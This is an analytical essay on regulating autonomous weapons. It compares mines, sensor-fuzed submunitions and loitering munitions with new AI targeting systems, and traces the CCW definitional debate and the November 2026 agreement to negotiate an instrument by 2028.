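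The order is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected that 90 days might not be enough time to analyze the risks to US troops, including the risk that an enemy could deliberately make a hastily fielded weapon attack the wrong target. The deadline fell in early September. No revised directive appears to be public, and later that month Wood and Hamilton were still describing the existing reviews.

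Congress may put some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it is hard to see how the office could take on more demanding tests.

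The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. For a learned profile, an image of the target, its score and the software version would be more useful than a list of weights, because investigators could run the same image through the same program and see whether it matched the profile again. A munition that explodes on impact would have to transmit these records before it hit.

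## Whether new rules on autonomous weapons should cover these older ones

A directive or a weapons review binds only the country that produced it. The parties to the CCW have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on them. Whether such rules would apply to mines, sensor-fuzed submunitions and Harpy depends first on how the rules define an autonomous weapon.

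### Is a mine an autonomous weapon?

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes mines, which it calls "rudimentary autonomous weapons". The definition covers any weapon that a person activates and that then applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised target profile. The weapon need not use AI. The ICRC lists weight among the things a sensor may measure. Sensor-fuzed munitions, some loitering munitions and the automatic guns on warships also qualify.

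Sari's distinction between weapons that react and weapons that search supports leaving those that only react out of new rules. Sari reports that states in the CCW talks widely regard such weapons as outside the definition of autonomous weapons. The United States said in 2025 that the talks had not focused on mines, for which the 1996 mine protocol "already provides a sound legal framework". The US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons also does not apply to mines.

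Searching is a real difference between the two groups, but it does not separate them completely. Some roadside mines use a second sensor to check a passing vehicle before they fire. With a camera and a learned profile, such a mine could recognise lorries much as a searching bomb does, though it would still wait for them to arrive.

The American argument also covers only part of the problem. The 1996 protocol has rules on where armies may lay anti-vehicle mines and, for some of them, how long the mines should stay active, but it doesn't require a mine to distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's. If new rules set standards for target profiles but exempted all mines, neither the new rules nor the protocol would apply such standards to the mine with the camera. It would make more sense to exempt mines only from new rules that duplicate the protocol.

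Even fewer rules deal specifically with sensor-fuzed submunitions. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some of them from its ban, and only the general rules of IHL apply to those.

### Identify, select and engage

The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, known as the GGE on LAWS, worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement. Much of the argument over how to define these weapons concerned the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". Everyone accepted that an autonomous weapon engages, or uses force against, its target. States disagreed about whether identifying a target is part of selecting it, and whether a weapon has to do both by itself to count as autonomous.

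Suppose a reconnaissance team marks three enemy tanks and a missile then chooses which one to hit. The missile selects its target but has not identified it. If a pilot instead fires a homing missile at one known tank, and the missile has to recognise that tank when it arrives, it arguably identifies its target but does not select it. A definition worded "identify and select" excludes both missiles, and changing "and" to "or" would include them.

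In November 2024 the group's draft used the phrase "identify and/or select, and engage". States that preferred "and" cited the group's 2019 report, but Sari points out that the report uses "or". In May 2025 the chair shortened the phrase to "select and engage", reasoning that selecting a target normally includes identifying it. Many delegations liked this because it left fewer loopholes. If "identify" were a separate requirement, a government might have an operator approve a list of identified vehicles and then argue that its weapon only selects from the list.

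Other states replied that identifying and selecting are distinct stages of targeting, and that the shorter phrase would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from others. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, restored "identify" and joined it to the other verbs with "and". In 2026, some delegations warned that even this definition could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces can use lawfully.

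The question is difficult partly because "identify" has no settled meaning. Sari finds at least five in the group's records. Nearly every guided weapon identifies targets if the word means detecting an object, but perhaps no existing weapon does if it means deciding that an object is a lawful target. A treaty whose definition required that decision might therefore apply to no existing weapon. Britain came close to a definition of that kind in 2018, when it suggested that a ship's automatic gun can detect targets within set parameters but cannot detect and select them by its own reasoning.

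The draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, covers any combination of weapons and supporting technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its operator intervening. Under this definition, a weapon can still be autonomous if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

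These clarifications could conflict. Suppose the commander in the earlier example has a photograph of four launchers in the valley and sends a weapon to find them. The launchers could count as a set of potential targets or as a specific group. If they are a specific group, the weapon is not autonomous for this attack, even though it alone will classify the object below it as a launcher or a lorry carrying pipes. The American directive similarly calls a weapon semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

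The exclusion also depends more on the attack than on the weapon. An artillery crew that fires SMArt 155 at a tank column under observation has probably determined a specific group of targets, but a crew that fires the same shell at a wood where tanks may be hiding probably has not. Such an exclusion can work in rules on how armed forces use weapons, but it works badly in rules on what they may develop or buy, because no one knows at that stage which kind of attack the shell will be used in.

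The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

### The rules the ICRC proposes

The ICRC has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. The treaty would ban those whose functioning and effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. It would restrict all others. The ICRC treats the existing rules on mines, submunitions and some other weapons as "indicative baselines", and several of its proposals follow them closely.

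| Proposed rule | Closest existing rule | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | The general ban on indiscriminate weapons; nothing specific to mines or submunitions | Users would have to understand the target profile and its risk of error |
| Ban on weapons that target people | The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines | The ban would reach weapons that search as well as those that wait |
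| Only military objectives by nature as targets | None; the 2008 treaty refers to "a single target object" of any kind | Armed forces could not use a profile for ordinary lorries |
| Limits on duration and area | One hour for unanchored sea mines out of control (1907); 30 and 120 days for some anti-personnel mines (1996) | The limits would cover every autonomous weapon, but the ICRC gives no figures |
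| Limit on the number of strikes | Fewer than ten submunitions in each munition (2008) | The limit would apply to a weapon's whole operation |
| Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Fences and guards around some minefields (1996) | The rule would cover all targets and all places |
| A person who can supervise and switch off the weapon, or else self-destruction or neutralisation | Self-destruction and self-deactivation (1996, 2008) | Human supervision would come first where feasible |

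Most of the older rules limit where a weapon operates, how long it lasts or how many charges it carries. The ban on anti-personnel mines does depend on what sets the weapon off, but it sets no standard for other mines. The ICRC's limit on targets and its demand for predictability would regulate the classifier itself, and the mine and submunition treaties offer few models for doing so.

These rules would affect the older weapons very unevenly. A ship's missile defence in open water would meet them easily. SMArt 155 would satisfy any reasonable limit on duration, but its users would have to know whether its target profile matches delivery vans and avoid using it where there are any. Harpy's signature library mostly fits the limit on targets, but its users could not send it to search an inhabited area for two hours.

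Anti-vehicle mines would have the most difficulty meeting the ICRC's proposed rules, because most of them would explode under a tractor as readily as under an army lorry. The ICRC says these rules would add to existing weapons treaties without replacing them. A new treaty using the ICRC's definition could therefore limit anti-vehicle mines more tightly than the restrictions CCW members failed to agree on in 2006 would have. Governments that resisted those restrictions have a reason to keep mines out of the definition.

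The ICRC also argues for acting early. In its account, the most successful bans came before armies had fielded the weapon and would have had to give it up, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s. This is a good argument for banning weapons that search for people, which have very little confirmed use. It is a weaker argument for new rules on Harpy or ships' defences, which armed forces already own and rely on.

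### The case for relying on existing law

The ICRC accepts that IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whatever the technology. It also says that a rigorous national review should already impose many of the limits it proposes. Opponents of a new treaty can therefore argue that states could improve their reviews rather than negotiate a treaty's wording for years.

A treaty might also prohibit too much. A rule against any use near civilians would prohibit even the search of the quiet road. If negotiators define the weapons too broadly, armed forces could lose ones that let them hit a single vehicle instead of shelling a whole field. The treaty would also mostly bind governments that already agree with it if the main producers refused to join. Russia and the United States stayed out of both the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

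These are serious objections, but the appeal to existing law works only if states agree on what it requires, and the ICRC points out that they do not. One government might treat a weapon's whole search as a single attack, while another counts each strike separately, so both could review the same weapon conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions. Few states are known to review weapons at all.

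The ICRC also credits the mine ban with a vast decrease in victims, even though major military powers never joined. Casualties have risen again recently, but the earlier fall suggests that a treaty can do some good even if such powers stay out.

At the Geneva conference in November, negotiators considered a compromise between these positions. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a draft under which a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Such an instrument could be useful if it settled, for example, whether each strike by a searching weapon is a separate attack. Merely repeating that attacks must comply with IHL would give a commander or a reviewer nothing new to apply.

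### What states agreed in November 2026

Supporters of a treaty came to the conference with a large majority. In October, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

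Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had reported that more than 70 governments accepted the expert group's work as a basis for negotiations. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) gives a figure of about 100 and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

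But the CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Løvold's account, the text then grew weaker through the last night. A "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

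Løvold favours a treaty and writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group, but Reuters also attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition.

The adopted mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", a phrase that does not specify whether the resulting rules would cover mines or shells such as SMArt 155. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 2028 as the date for a possible accord. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could be binding or optional.

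The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward", according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The diplomat's verdict seems about right. Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the expert group was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", so a mandate to produce the instrument itself is some progress. But Russia or the United States can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding or having much substance.

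Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of a mine ban took that route after CCW states agreed only to restrictions in May 1996, and they had a treaty 16 months later. The treaty contained a clear prohibition, but several major military powers did not join. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons would probably face the same choice between a clear prohibition and the participation of major military powers.

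### How far the history of mines is a guide

Mines illustrate the problem of identifying targets by proxy well, because a camera that recognises a model of lorry is often no better than a pressure plate at identifying whose lorry it is. The fuzes that manufacturers rated only by stationary weight also show why testers have to test weapons on more than the intended target.

New rules could also revive the long dispute over what "designed" means. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" to target people, so a maker could not escape it just by labelling a weapon anti-vehicle. It is less clear how the ban would treat an anti-vehicle weapon whose learned target profile sometimes matches a person on a motorbike. The weapon's makers, like those of the tilt rod, could truthfully say they never meant it to hit people.

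The comparison is weaker for enforcement. An inspector can see whether an anti-vehicle mine has a tilt rod, and a government can destroy its stock of banned mines and invite others to count them. But a drone that recognises tanks may contain the same camera and computer as one that recognises people. A software update could turn the first into the second overnight, and another could reverse the change before an inspection.

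Mines also stay where soldiers put them, so an army can fence and mark a minefield, while people under a searching munition may not know that it is there. On the other hand, a commander chooses a new search area for each launch and can use current information to do so, whereas soldiers who laid mines along a front line cannot move them when the front moves.

Because mines last so long, they are a poor guide to how much harm one searching weapon will do. If ten tractors a day drive over a mine for 20 years, they make about 73,000 passes, perhaps nearly all of them after the war. A munition that scans 200 lorries on one flight and then destroys itself has far fewer chances for error. A time limit, the most useful safeguard for many mines, would therefore achieve much less for a weapon that runs out of fuel in a few hours anyway.

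Frequent use can cancel out that advantage. An army that launches one such munition every day will scan 73,000 lorries in a year. A rule that limited only the duration of each flight would not change this total, so a limit on the number of launches, or on the roads the munitions may search, would protect more people.

Price affects how selective an army wants a weapon to be. Mines are cheap, so armies could lay them in huge numbers and lose little when one exploded under the wrong vehicle. A shell such as SMArt 155 is expensive, which gives an army its own reason to want a narrow target profile. That reason is weaker for learned recognition, because the software costs almost nothing to copy and the drone that carries it may be cheap. An army with thousands of such drones might accept misses and mistakes much as armies did with mines.
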